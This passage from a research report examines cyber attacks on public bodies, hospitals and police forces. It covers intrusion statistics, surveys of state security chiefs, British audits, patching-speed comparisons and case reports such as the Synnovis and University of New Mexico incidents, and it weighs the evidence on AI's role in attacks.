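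The incident data mostly support this view. Exploits began about a third of intrusions in Mandiant's and Verizon's latest figures, and 40% in IBM's, according to ComplexDiscovery. Mandiant's figure, 32%, covers only intrusions where its investigators could identify the way in. But Kutscher also notes that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running. They topped Mandiant's list well before any model could write a dependable exploit, so their rank is not a sign of AI use.

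Palo Alto Networks, a security firm cited by CSIS, found that weaknesses in identity controls, such as passwords and account permissions, played a material part in almost 90% of the incidents it investigated. This is compatible with Mandiant's 32%, because an intruder can enter through a software flaw and then use a stolen administrator password to move around the network. In 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025, the attackers used no malicious software.

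The evidence on phishing is harder to interpret. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on ordinary ones, according to CSIS. Yet as chatbots became widely available, email phishing's share of the intrusions Mandiant investigated fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, SecurityWeek reports. The number of successful phishing emails may have grown even as their share fell, or criminals may have switched to the telephone.

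The later cases weaken CSIS's argument but do not overturn it. The firewall attacks involved a tailored exploit for newly patched flaws, from an attacker who had access to AI tools, and UAT-10147 used agents to improve exploits as it went. Both are closer to the laboratory results than most of the cases available to CSIS. But the firewall attacker was probably a capable espionage group, and UAT-10147 relied at least partly on exploits that others had published. The advice for a small public body therefore stays much the same. Multi-factor login, which requires a code or key as well as a password, would limit what an intruder could do with a stolen password, whether or not AI had helped to steal it.

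### Which attacks come to light

The documented cases are not a representative sample of attacks. Talos learned of UAT-10147's methods because the group had left a server open to the public by mistake. More careful groups leave fewer records, and they may use AI more or less than careless groups do. Developers' misuse reports also miss attackers' use of open-weight models on their own machines.

Attacks also take time to discover. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Some attacks from the autumn of 2026 have probably not been discovered yet. SecurityWeek reports that 34% of victims learned of the breach from someone outside the organisation. A council with nobody watching for breaches on its behalf may take even longer to find out.

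AI's role may be unclear even in a well-investigated case. CSIS expects AI to make attackers harder to identify, because generated code looks alike and generated text lacks the language errors that used to be clues. Investigators may miss the use of AI for the same reason. They can also overstate its role, since many programmers now use a coding assistant, and finding one on an attacker's machine shows only that the attacker had it. Dream blamed a Chinese group partly because the attackers used Chinese models, but people all over the world use DeepSeek and Kimi.

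Most of these records come from companies that sell protection. CSIS quotes the security firm CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using a chatbot to write its emails, such a count could rise by 100 even though the gang attacks no more often. AI developers have mixed interests, because a misuse report shows that they are watching for criminals but also that their safeguards failed. Palo Alto Networks had good reason not to admit that attackers had broken into its firewalls, so its confirmation is stronger evidence of the October attacks than Dream's report alone.

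## Surveys and audits: staff, money and patching speed in public bodies

An attacker with a working exploit still needs an unpatched machine, and the number of those depends on the staff who maintain them. Surveys record how well those staff think they are coping, auditors check, and security companies scan the internet for unpatched flaws. The results show that public bodies are short of staff and money and burdened with old systems, but not that they patch more slowly than private companies, although people in the industry often assume they do.

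### What American state security chiefs report

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consultancy Deloitte survey the officials in charge of cyber security in each American state every two years. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, which began collecting answers in late October 2025, covers all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. It had 52 respondents, one of whom left some questions blank, so each person counts for about two percentage points in the results.

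In 2022, 48% of the state chief information security officers surveyed were extremely or very confident that their state's information was safe from cyber threats. By 2026, that share had fallen to 22%, or about 11 people. Deloitte's press release, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), gives the 2026 figure as 26%, but Deloitte's later writing uses the study's 22%.

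In the most quoted result, 63% of the chiefs were not very confident or not confident at all in the security of state information held within local government and public higher education, up from 35% in 2022. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* describes them as unsure that their state can secure the data of government agencies and public universities, but the question left out the states' own agencies. The chiefs were mostly judging networks that they do not run, since 77% of them are responsible only for their state's executive branch.

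The wording also affects the result. When NASCIO and Deloitte asked the same people about the cyber security practices of local governments, 45% were somewhat confident, 43% were not very confident and nobody was very confident. On the earlier question, only 26% were at least somewhat confident. The chiefs may think that councils have sensible practices but face attackers too strong for them, or they may worry more about universities. Either way, the 63% figure does not estimate how many councils are badly protected.

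47% of the chiefs lacked confidence that their state's information was protected from AI-enabled attacks (35% were not very confident and 12% not confident at all). That was up from 41% in 2024, a difference of about three people. Meanwhile, the share who saw AI-enabled attacks as a serious threat for the coming year fell from 71% to 55%. More of them, 78%, saw breaches through contractors and other partners as a serious threat, up from 44% in 2022. The survey opened more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the answers are almost certainly of little use for judging the models that worry officials now.

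The survey covers nearly every state, so sampling error is not a problem, but turnover may be. The 2024 edition found that the average chief had been in the job for less than two years, so many of the people who answered in 2026 had not answered in 2022. Some of the fall in confidence could come from new chiefs taking a gloomier view of the same systems.

The answers about money are harder to dismiss because they report facts rather than opinions. Eight states reported cuts to their cyber security budgets, three of them by more than 5%, whereas no state had reported a cut in the 2024 survey. The share of states reporting an increase of 6% or more fell from 40% to 22%. However, the question as printed covers budgets for 2023 and 2024, so the cuts may be older than the survey's date suggests. NASCIO and Deloitte also warn that states often include security spending in wider IT budgets, where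 even the chiefs have trouble adding it up.

Only 22% of the chiefs said their staff had the skills they needed, down from 47% in 2024, and eight said their staff had significant gaps. Yet the share that named a lack of available professionals among their five main barriers fell from 50% in 2022 to 22%, while the share that named an insufficient budget rose from 25% to 59%. Murphy and Stone expected public bodies to lose a bidding war for scarce experts. In the American states, experts seem to have become easier to find, but the states cannot pay for enough posts.

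### What auditors found in the British government

Audits reduce the problem of self-reporting but seldom remove it. Until 2023 the British government asked departments to rate their own cyber security, and estimated from their answers that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards. It then introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check the departments' ratings. In the first year, 35 departments rated 72 of their critical IT systems and reviewers checked 58 of them, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

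The reviewers found several basic controls at a low level of maturity, including tracking equipment and software, watching for intruders and planning the response to an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high". Departments had chosen the systems for their importance, so the first year's reviews did not directly assess less important systems, which may get less attention.

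The National Audit Office also found that one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. In several departments more than half the cyber security posts were vacant, and 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. The Cabinet Office team meant to help departments began in November 2022 with about 32% of its posts vacant. Departments blamed the salaries they can offer and slow civil service recruitment. Their complaint differs from the American one because they had posts but could not fill them.

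Old equipment makes the shortage worse, because few people still know how to maintain it and its makers may no longer repair it. In March 2024 departments reported at least 228 such "legacy" systems. They rated 63 red, meaning that problems were likely and would be serious. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. The government had allocated departments £1.3 billion for cyber security and old systems in its 2021 spending review, but after January 2023 some departments cut back their security programmes to pay for other things.

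GovAssure left these old systems out because many of its standards would not apply to them. The government therefore had independent checks on important systems but only departments' own, less detailed assessments of the oldest ones. The audit did not cover local government.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the number of legacy systems at 319 in January 2025, 91 more than ten months earlier, though departments may just have counted more thoroughly. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned that the government's list was incomplete. Officials had not asked every public body for information, some of those asked had not replied, and nobody had updated the list during 2025. Mian also asked the committee to keep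 the list confidential because it would show criminals where to look. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check which services depend on the systems.

In May 2026, the *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) explained why the department could not turn this information into a government-wide list of priorities. In another letter, the Permanent Secretary (2026) postponed better measurement of legacy technology until autumn 2026, citing a lack of resources. HTN, a health technology news site, quotes an official estimate that 28% of the government's technology is legacy. This gives a rough idea of the scale, but the department cannot yet say which part of that 28% most needs replacing.

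### How long fixes take

An attacker cannot tell from vacancy rates or confidence how long a flaw will stay open. Measurements of patching speed are a better guide, although they use different start and end points.

The best public-sector figures come from a British service that scans about 6,000 public bodies, including hospitals, GP surgeries and ambulance trusts, and alerts them to flaws visible from the internet. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published in February 2026, reports that the median time to fix a flaw in domain records, which direct users to the right website, fell from 50 days to 8. The 84% in the title applies only to these flaws. The median for other flaws fell by 40%, from 53 days to 32.

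The number of days to a fix is counted from when the service sends an alert. A body that is alerted ten days after a patch comes out and installs it 32 days later has been vulnerable for 42 days. It is also unclear how officials timed the earlier fixes, if the bodies had no such alerts before the service existed. The service resolves about 400 confirmed flaws a month, or roughly one for every 15 bodies it scans. That is a small part of a hospital's patching, most of which concerns machines that are not visible from outside its network.

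The usual comparison is with Verizon's median of 43 days for organisations in general to patch a flaw fully. That figure and the British public bodies' 32 days measure different tasks, so the lower number does not show that the public bodies patch faster. Verizon's data also cover public bodies, as its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) has separate sections on healthcare and public administration.

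Tenable (2025), a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, compared how quickly different sectors fixed a flaw in Cisco equipment that attackers were already using. American federal agencies had a deadline of seven days to fix it. Government organisations took 116 days on average, nearly 17 times the deadline, yet government was among the three fastest sectors. Because the 116 days is a mean, the typical organisation may have been quicker.

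Another figure, 361 days, often appears in arguments about government. Nextgov's *AI is compressing attack timelines. Here's how agencies can respond* (2026), a commentary by an executive of the software company GitLab, says organisations take this long to fix half of their open internet-facing flaws. It adds, without supporting data, that the numbers for public bodies are often worse.

The original source is SecurityScorecard and Cyentia's *The Fast and the Frivolous*, a study of 1.6 million organisations of all kinds around the world between early 2019 and early 2022. It covers 2,429 types of flaw that a scanner can recognise from outside, and excludes internal networks. The researchers used survival analysis to estimate the share of flaws still open at a given time after discovery. A quarter had closed after 153 days, half after 361 and three quarters after 537. The 361 days is therefore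 a half-life for flaws in organisations generally, not the median time a government body takes to install an urgent patch.

Survival analysis includes flaws that remain unfixed, while a median of completed fixes leaves them out, and the effect can be large. Suppose a council has ten flaws, fixes three of them on days 10, 20 and 30, and leaves the other seven open for more than a year. The median for its completed fixes is 20 days, but its half-life (the time taken to fix half of all flaws) is over a year. If the British figures count only completed fixes, the difference in method explains some of the gap between 32 days and 361.

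Veracode's *Securing Public Sector Software in 2026* (2026) gives another half-life, 243 days, alongside its account of the public sector's problems, but this figure too covers organisations of all kinds. Veracode tests application code, so many of the flaws it finds need a programmer to rewrite code rather than an IT worker to install a patch.

| Source | Whose systems | What it measures | Result |
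|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | 6,000 public bodies | Domain flaws, from alert to fix | Median 8 days |
| UK government | 6,000 public bodies | Other flaws visible from the internet, from alert to fix | Median 32 days |
| Verizon | Organisations in general | Time to patch a flaw fully | Median 43 days |
| Tenable | Government organisations | One Cisco flaw already in use by attackers | Mean 116 days |
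| Veracode | Organisations in general | Flaws in applications | Half fixed in 243 days |
| SecurityScorecard and Cyentia | Organisations in general | Flaws visible from the internet | Half fixed in 361 days |

SecurityScorecard and Cyentia compared how quickly 20 sectors fix security flaws. Public administration was near the middle, taking about a year to fix half of its flaws. Finance was the third slowest at 426 days, mostly because of insurers, as banks were fast. However, about 62% of public bodies had at least one open flaw visible from the internet, the second-highest share of any sector, compared with 49% in finance. Public bodies seem to have more flaws to fix, but they don't seem unusually slow at fixing them.

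Comparing well with other sectors offers public bodies little protection if every sector patches slowly. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and then used it against government customers. If an exploit is ready on the first day, even a body that patches in 32 days is exposed for about a month.

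### Hospitals and police forces

The figures for healthcare are worse than those for government. SecurityScorecard and Cyentia give healthcare's vulnerabilities a half-life of about 15 months, even longer than in finance. They stress that organisations within a sector differ more than sectors do, and many hospitals patch faster than companies in quicker sectors. The 15-month figure also excludes much of the equipment that makes hospitals difficult to patch, because a scan from outside does not detect infusion pumps or medical scanners on an internal network. Updates to these devices may have to wait for the manufacturer's certification.

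The study compares organisations by size across all sectors, but it does not separate rural hospitals from large ones. Organisations with up to ten employees took 364 days to fix half their flaws, and those with more than 1,000 took 214. If healthcare follows the same pattern, a village clinic would be slower than a hospital group, despite having far fewer machines. Averages for the sector would then understate the clinic's exposure and overstate the group's.

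The security firm DNSFilter reports that healthcare organisations rely on AI systems they do not monitor carefully, because their security teams are too stretched (Geller, 2026, *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*). DNSFilter sells security products and has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits with hospitals' other difficulties. A team that has no time to monitor AI tools is also unlikely to have time for a sudden rise in patches.

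The same scanning data groups police with courts, prisons and fire services under "justice, public order and safety". This category was the second slowest of eight kinds of government body, after space research, and took roughly 15 months to close half its flaws. SecurityScorecard and Cyentia note that the slower kinds commonly operate at state and local level. The category is too broad to show how much of the delay is due to police forces, or whether small forces do worse than large ones.

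Police forces also depend on suppliers, and the American survey is a useful but indirect guide to that risk. In it, 31% of state security chiefs were not very confident in the security practices of their contractors and other partners, up from 15% in 2022. Only 2% were very confident, down from 21%. These chiefs work for whole states, which have more bargaining power than a small police force.

### Why fixes take so long

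Administrative procedures cause some of the delay. In an essay on AI and government security, Deloitte describes agencies where several offices own parts of the same system, staff compile reports by hand, testing takes a long time, and each change needs several cautious approvals. Cohen said of the nine-hour exploit that most approval meetings would not have convened in that time. The procedures guard against bad updates, but agencies designed them for attackers who needed weeks.

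Staff cannot always turn a system off, even with approval. Deloitte points out that emergency services, public health systems, courts and benefits systems run continuously and depend on old, interconnected technology. It says vendor limits or slow procurement will leave some of that technology vulnerable. Extra staff would not remove those limits.

Missing inventories also delay patching, though less visibly. The British reviewers found weak tracking of equipment and software even in departments with large IT budgets, and Axios reports the same problem in many American state and local bodies. If a council has forgotten a server, its records may show prompt patching because the server is not in them. The British alerts address this problem directly, and the fall from 53 to 32 days suggests, but does not prove, that part of the old delay came from people not knowing what to fix or how.

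The length of the list matters a great deal. Organisations with ten or fewer open flaws closed half of them in about a month, while those with hundreds took about a year. SecurityScorecard and Cyentia found that organisations typically close about 10% of their open flaws each month, however many they have, and Veracode gives the same rate for applications. At that rate, a backlog stops growing when

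open flaws × 10% = new flaws per month

A council with 20 new flaws a month would settle at a backlog of 200 unfixed flaws. If new flaws quadrupled, as disclosures did in the year to October 2026, the backlog would settle at 800.

Even that may be optimistic, because the 10% rule comes from comparing organisations with long and short lists, and those with long lists often have more staff. A team of two that can close 20 flaws a month would still close only 20 if 80 arrived, and its backlog would grow by 60 a month for as long as that rate continued. Backlogs were already growing at 41% of the organisations in the study before AI increased the number of disclosures.

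A team that cannot fix every flaw should start with the most dangerous. In the scanning data, organisations fixed flaws with published exploits no faster than others, and flaws rated critical hardly any faster. These data end in early 2022, and the American government has since put more pressure on its own agencies. According to Veracode, new rules replaced the earlier deadlines in 2026 and now give federal agencies two weeks to fix most flaws that attackers are known to use, and as little as three days for the most dangerous.

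States, counties and private hospitals have no such federal deadline, and setting one does not provide the staff needed to meet it. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, lists old infrastructure, staff shortages and large software inventories as familiar obstacles. Hemant Baidwan, a former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security, acknowledged that the shorter times would be difficult but thought the traditional pace was no longer sustainable. Tenable's figure of 116 days suggests he is right about the difficulty, although its government category may include bodies that the old seven-day rule did not cover.

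### Places with no security staff

Most of these figures describe organisations that have security staff, but in some rural towns and school districts, nobody works on cyber security as a main job. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that the person in charge of IT might also be the school nurse, or the town clerk's grandson. Veracode reports that 61% of American school districts pay for security out of general funds rather than a dedicated budget, so security spending competes with the schools' other needs.

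Median patching times can hide councils that never patch. Suppose 80 of 100 councils install a patch after 30 days and 20 never install it. The median is 30 days, the same as if all 100 had installed it then. An attacker scanning for unpatched machines after that would find the other 20.

Vacancy rates can also hide a lack of staff. A department with ten security posts and five people has a vacancy rate of 50%, while a town that has never created a post has no vacancies. The state chiefs who answered the NASCIO and Deloitte survey were describing such towns from the outside. Their low confidence is weak evidence about any one council, but the smallest places may have no member of staff who could have given a better answer.

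## Case reports: hospitals and police forces that lost their systems

The effect of a successful attack on patients and residents depends on which services stop, how long they stay down and who can fill the gap. Accounts of past incidents cover this fairly well for hospitals but much less well for police forces. They rarely explain how the attackers got in, so it is hard to know whether faster patching would have helped. They also overrepresent the worst attacks, because an attack that forces a hospital to turn ambulances away is in the news within hours, while one that its IT staff stop may never become public.

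### Synnovis, June 2024

Synnovis tests blood, urine and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in England. It belongs to the laboratory company SYNLAB and two London hospital groups, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust and Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust. On 3 June 2024 a ransomware attack severely reduced the number of tests it could process, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). SC Magazine UK's *Synnovis 2024 Attack 'Contributing Factor' in Patient Death* (2025) names the attackers as Qilin, a criminal group.

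Doctors who cannot get blood results or quickly match blood for a transfusion have to postpone care. In the first sixteen weeks the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to unvalidated management figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Nearly all the postponements came early. In the sixteenth week the trusts postponed six appointments and five procedures, none of them cancer treatments.

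Synnovis restored its systems in order of clinical priority, leaving administrative systems such as purchasing until last. By late September 2024, almost four months after the attack, family doctors across south-east London had their testing services back, but the blood transfusion systems were still not running. Synnovis had restored all its services by December, about six months after the attack.

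The hospitals relied heavily on outside help during those months. Other parts of the NHS took on some of the work. NHS London's medical director credited this "mutual aid" with keeping planned operations and transplants going, although the trusts had already postponed many procedures. The NHS appealed for donors with type O blood, which hospitals can give to many patients when they cannot match blood quickly, and was still appealing in late September. Synnovis brought in specialists to manage the incident and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the police.

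Dealing with the stolen data took far longer than restoring the tests. The criminals published files from an administrative drive on 20 June 2024, but Synnovis found no evidence that they had published its main database of test requests and results (questions and answers accompanying NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*). The files were fragmentary, and Synnovis needed more than a year to work out whose data they contained. Each affected hospital or clinic then had to review its own share and decide whether to tell patients. In June 2026, another NHS trust confirmed that the thieves had taken its patients' data (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*).

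NHS England's summary does not explain how the attackers got in, give the cost of the recovery or mention AI. AI models were still poor at writing exploits in June 2024, so the gang is unlikely to have relied on one to break in, though it could have used a chatbot for smaller jobs such as drafting emails.

### University of New Mexico, October 2026

The University of New Mexico Health System runs the state's only burn unit, only children's hospital and only highest-level trauma centre. On 26 October 2026, a cyberattack led it to divert ambulances to other hospitals in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that staff received a phone alert telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer and take their mobile devices off the hospital's Wi-Fi.

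The health system suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Greig later reported dozens of cancellations. That figure looks low, because SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the health system canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics.

Systems began to return late on Monday afternoon, and the hospital planned to keep all its appointments on Tuesday. The university's medical, nursing and pharmacy classes stayed cancelled, and non-essential staff stayed at home. All systems were working again by Wednesday, and the university said it had paid no ransom (Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*).

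A ransomware gang called BYOD, which had appeared the month before, claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines and stolen data on patients, students and employees. University officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices, not the core servers, and the FBI began a forensic analysis, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). Both sides had reason to slant their accounts, since the gang wanted to look dangerous and the university wanted to reassure its patients. The quick recovery fits the university's account better, because wiping and reinstalling desktop computers is usually much faster than rebuilding servers.

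On Tuesday the gang apologised, said it had not known that the machines were used to treat patients, and claimed to be offering the decryption keys for free. But it kept the stolen data and offered to destroy people's personal information if they paid $2,500. The hospital was already restoring systems on Monday, so the free keys could not have started the recovery, but they could have helped later if the staff used them.

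Greig does not report how the attackers got in or what recovery cost, and does not link the attack to AI. The university said the police investigation limited what it could share. By October 2026, criminals could get hold of agents that write exploits, so the date of this attack, unlike that of the Synnovis attack, is not evidence against AI use.

Two days is a short outage for a large hospital. Greig compares the case with the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which also runs its state's only children's hospital and only top-level trauma centre. A ransomware attack in March 2026 severely limited both for weeks. University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, was attacked a few days before the New Mexico attack and worked without critical systems through a weekend and into Monday.

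Size doesn't explain the difference either. A community hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, suffered a cyber incident on 9 November, and some of its functions were still not working nine days later (Flavin, 2026, *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*). A small hospital has fewer machines to rebuild but also fewer people to rebuild them, and there are too few cases here to tell which matters more.

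A cyberattack can keep costing a hospital money after its computers are running again. *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the credit rating agency Fitch links attacks to financial stress and to the ratings of vulnerable hospitals. A hospital with a lower rating generally pays more to borrow, which leaves less money for the equipment and staff that would limit the damage from the next attack.

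### Deaths and delayed care

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the Synnovis attack. The trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The other factors may have been enough to cause the death even if the laboratory had been working.

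In an earlier case, in September 2020, a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, forced an ambulance to take a woman with an aortic aneurysm to another emergency department more than an hour away, and she died. *Ransomware*, a study by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that prosecutors concluded they could not prove the attack had caused her death. They had to meet a higher standard than the London investigators, who asked only what had contributed to a death.

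Investigations of individual deaths can miss those that nobody thinks to connect with an attack, such as the death of a stroke patient who was treated 40 minutes late and died weeks afterwards. Researchers can look for such deaths by comparing death rates during attacks with the rates they would otherwise expect. RUSI cites a 2023 paper from the University of Minnesota's School of Public Health, which estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021.

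That is about 7 to 11 deaths a year. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, so the figure leaves out most younger patients. When RUSI wrote, no peer-reviewed journal had published the paper, and other researchers had questioned whether its findings were statistically significant.

Deaths caused by an attack are hard to distinguish statistically because many hospital patients die in any case. If the attacked hospitals would normally expect 1,000 patient deaths in the weeks concerned (an invented number), chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 32, the square root of 1,000. An excess of 42 deaths would be 1.3 times the typical variation, which could easily be chance. An excess of 67 would be 2.1 times, just past the level of about two that researchers usually require. Researchers could therefore miss dozens of deaths that an attack caused, or blame an attack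 for dozens that were due to chance.

The Minnesota estimate also ends in 2021, before AI could have made much difference to attackers. If AI makes attacks more frequent but no more severe, deaths should rise roughly in line with hospital outages. They could rise faster if outages overlap, because patients would have fewer hospitals to go to.

Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* reports that the FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector. Manufacturing was next, with 355. Such totals are a poor substitute for studies of outcomes, because an attack that closes an emergency department counts the same as one that locks a billing office's files.

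### Police forces

The public record on police forces is thinner than the one on hospitals. Most of it is news reports written within days of an incident, when officials know little and don't share all of it. The reports usually state whether emergency calls still work, but seldom how the attackers got in or what the recovery cost.

The outage of Valcour, Vermont's system for dispatching officers and keeping records, is one of the better documented cases. Valcour serves nearly all the state's law enforcement agencies and many of its fire and ambulance services, according to *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident* (Putman, 2026). The supplier warned the state of a possible security threat on 16 November 2026, and officials took the system down that night or the following morning. Two reports in VTDigger, a local news site, differ on which.

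Emergency calls and services continued. Dispatchers switched to backup procedures, and several police departments lost the web pages where residents report incidents, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). In Brattleboro, in southern Vermont, police began recording incidents by hand. Their chief, Jeremy Evans, said officers were arriving as quickly as before but knew less about the situation and the people involved, which can put them at greater risk (Solsaa, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*, 2026).

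The system was still down on 3 December, after more than two weeks. The state hoped to have a temporary digital replacement by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January. If it keeps to that schedule, Vermont's police will have worked without their usual records for at least six weeks. The state was also considering a return to the system that Valcour had replaced.

Officials shut the system down as a precaution against a "potential" threat, much as the hospital in New Mexico told its staff to unplug their computers. That may well have been the right decision, but it means that the length of an outage does not measure how much damage an attacker did. Flavin and Solsaa do not link the incident to AI, and the state's chief information officer said she had seen no evidence that it was related to other recent attacks.

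Town police departments could do little to shorten the outage because the supplier and a state agency were running the investigation. Even a department with excellent IT staff had to wait for them. In Nather's terms, the departments lacked influence over their own security, whatever their budgets.

Shorter reports from other American forces describe a similar pattern, in which emergency response continues but information goes missing. Police in Cranston, Rhode Island, shut down their network in November after a suspected intrusion, but their phones and radios still worked and they kept answering calls (DysruptionHub's *Cranston Police Department in Rhode Island shuts network after suspected cyber intrusion* (2026)). In Kansas in August, a sheriff's office lost its inmate reports and its system for booking fingerprint appointments, while emergency calls were unaffected (DysruptionHub's *Suspicious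 activity disrupts Douglas County sheriff’s online services in Kansas*). A Mississippi sheriff warned in November that the public jail roster might be out of date (DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident disrupts Lauderdale County Sheriff's Office systems in Mississippi* (2026)).

In August, dispatchers in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, temporarily could not look up driving records, criminal records or active warrants, according to DysruptionHub's *Merrimack County, New Hampshire, cybersecurity incident disrupts police records access*. An officer who stops a car during such an outage may not learn that the driver is wanted for a violent crime.

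Attacks on emergency services often seem to disrupt dispatch software. *Protecting the Frontline* (Kaine, 2026) reports that the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a group that shares warnings among emergency services, counted 382 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 328 in 2024. Dispatch systems accounted for 66% of the incidents that hit mission-critical technology. Most of these began as an attack on a city's main network and spread to the police or fire systems. A police force's security may therefore depend on how quickly the city government patches its computers.

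Kaine also says that AI-written messages are the main reason phishing became the most common way into public safety networks in 2025. He does not explain how analysts recognised AI-written text, and his post appeared on the blog of Motorola Solutions, which sells dispatch systems and security services. Mandiant, whose investigations cover organisations of all kinds, found that email phishing was declining as a means of entry.

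In August 2026, after completing an inquiry, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded ACRO, the criminal records office, over a 2023 breach. The ICO blamed failures in patching and security monitoring, according to *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach* (Muncaster, 2026). These failures potentially exposed the personal information of up to 10,000 people (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

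The ACRO case, which predates models that could write dependable exploits, links slow patching to harm more directly than any of the hospital cases. The regulator took about three years to publish its findings. If inquiries into the autumn 2026 attacks take as long, the public will not learn how the attacks began until 2029.

### Neighbours and shared suppliers

When a hospital turns ambulances away, other hospitals have to take the patients. John Riggi calls this the "ransomware blast radius" in his Think Global Health article. Hospitals that weren't attacked become crowded, and people with strokes, heart attacks or serious injuries travel further for treatment. In New Mexico, some ambulances had to go to hospitals in Santa Fe, about 60 miles away, and no other hospital in the state offered the same level of trauma care.

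The burden on neighbouring hospitals grows faster than the number of hospitals that close. Suppose a city has four equal hospitals that each receive 40 ambulances a day. If one closes, each of the other three receives about 53, a rise of a third. If two close, the remaining two receive 80 each, double the usual number. If three close, the last must take all 160. A hospital can usually take a third more patients for a day or two by postponing routine work, but no hospital can quadruple its intake.

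In early 2025 the Qilin group attacked the municipal court in Cleveland, Ohio. The court closed for a week and took more than three weeks to return to normal, according to CivAI's *AI in Local Government*, an article written with the National League of Cities. Staff halted background checks and had to reschedule dozens of trials, which caused delays for defendants, witnesses and anyone waiting for a check. The article cites reports that Qilin and similar groups have adopted AI, but does not say that Qilin used it against the court.

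Neighbours can help only if their own systems still work, so sharing a supplier is a weakness. Suppose three towns' police forces each lose their records system on one day in 100. All three lose it together on one day in a million if they use separate suppliers and the failures are unrelated, but on one day in 100 if they share a supplier. In Vermont an officer in one town could not simply ask the next town to look up a name, because nearly every force had lost the same system.

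London was luckier because laboratories elsewhere in the NHS were unaffected by the Synnovis attack and could take on some of the work. The attack hit two large hospital trusts and the family doctors around them at once. If Synnovis had tested blood for the whole city, help would have had to come from much further away.

Separate suppliers give less protection when their products contain the same flaw. The October attacks on firewalls through PHP show how one programming language can leave many organisations vulnerable on the same day, even though the attackers chose few targets. If AI shortens the time between a patch and a mass attack, more outages could happen at the same time. This is an inference from the laboratory tests and the ambulance calculations, and none of the hospital or police cases here demonstrates it.

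### When many organisations need help at once

Few hospitals or police forces employ people who can track down an intruder and rebuild a compromised network. The rest call in outside specialists, known as incident responders, as Synnovis did. In October 2026 there were too few incident responders to meet demand.

Reuters surveyed 16 companies in incident response, technology and insurance. Most reported large increases in breaches that month, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. The firms measured different things, so the figures in the table are not strictly comparable.

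| Firm | Change reported for October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold increase in calls from regular customers | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe ones level | October 2025 |
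| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

Sygnia's chief executive described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would get back to the company when it had capacity.

Britain's experience was similar but less clear. *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) reports that employees at several incident response firms said they were turning clients away, while others described heavy but manageable workloads. The ICO received 1,371 reports of cyber incidents between July and September, more than in any earlier quarter. Yet ransomware reports fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, with only 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the growth was in the "other" category,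 which may include data thefts in which no files were encrypted. Such thefts are serious, but they do not usually stop a hospital from operating.

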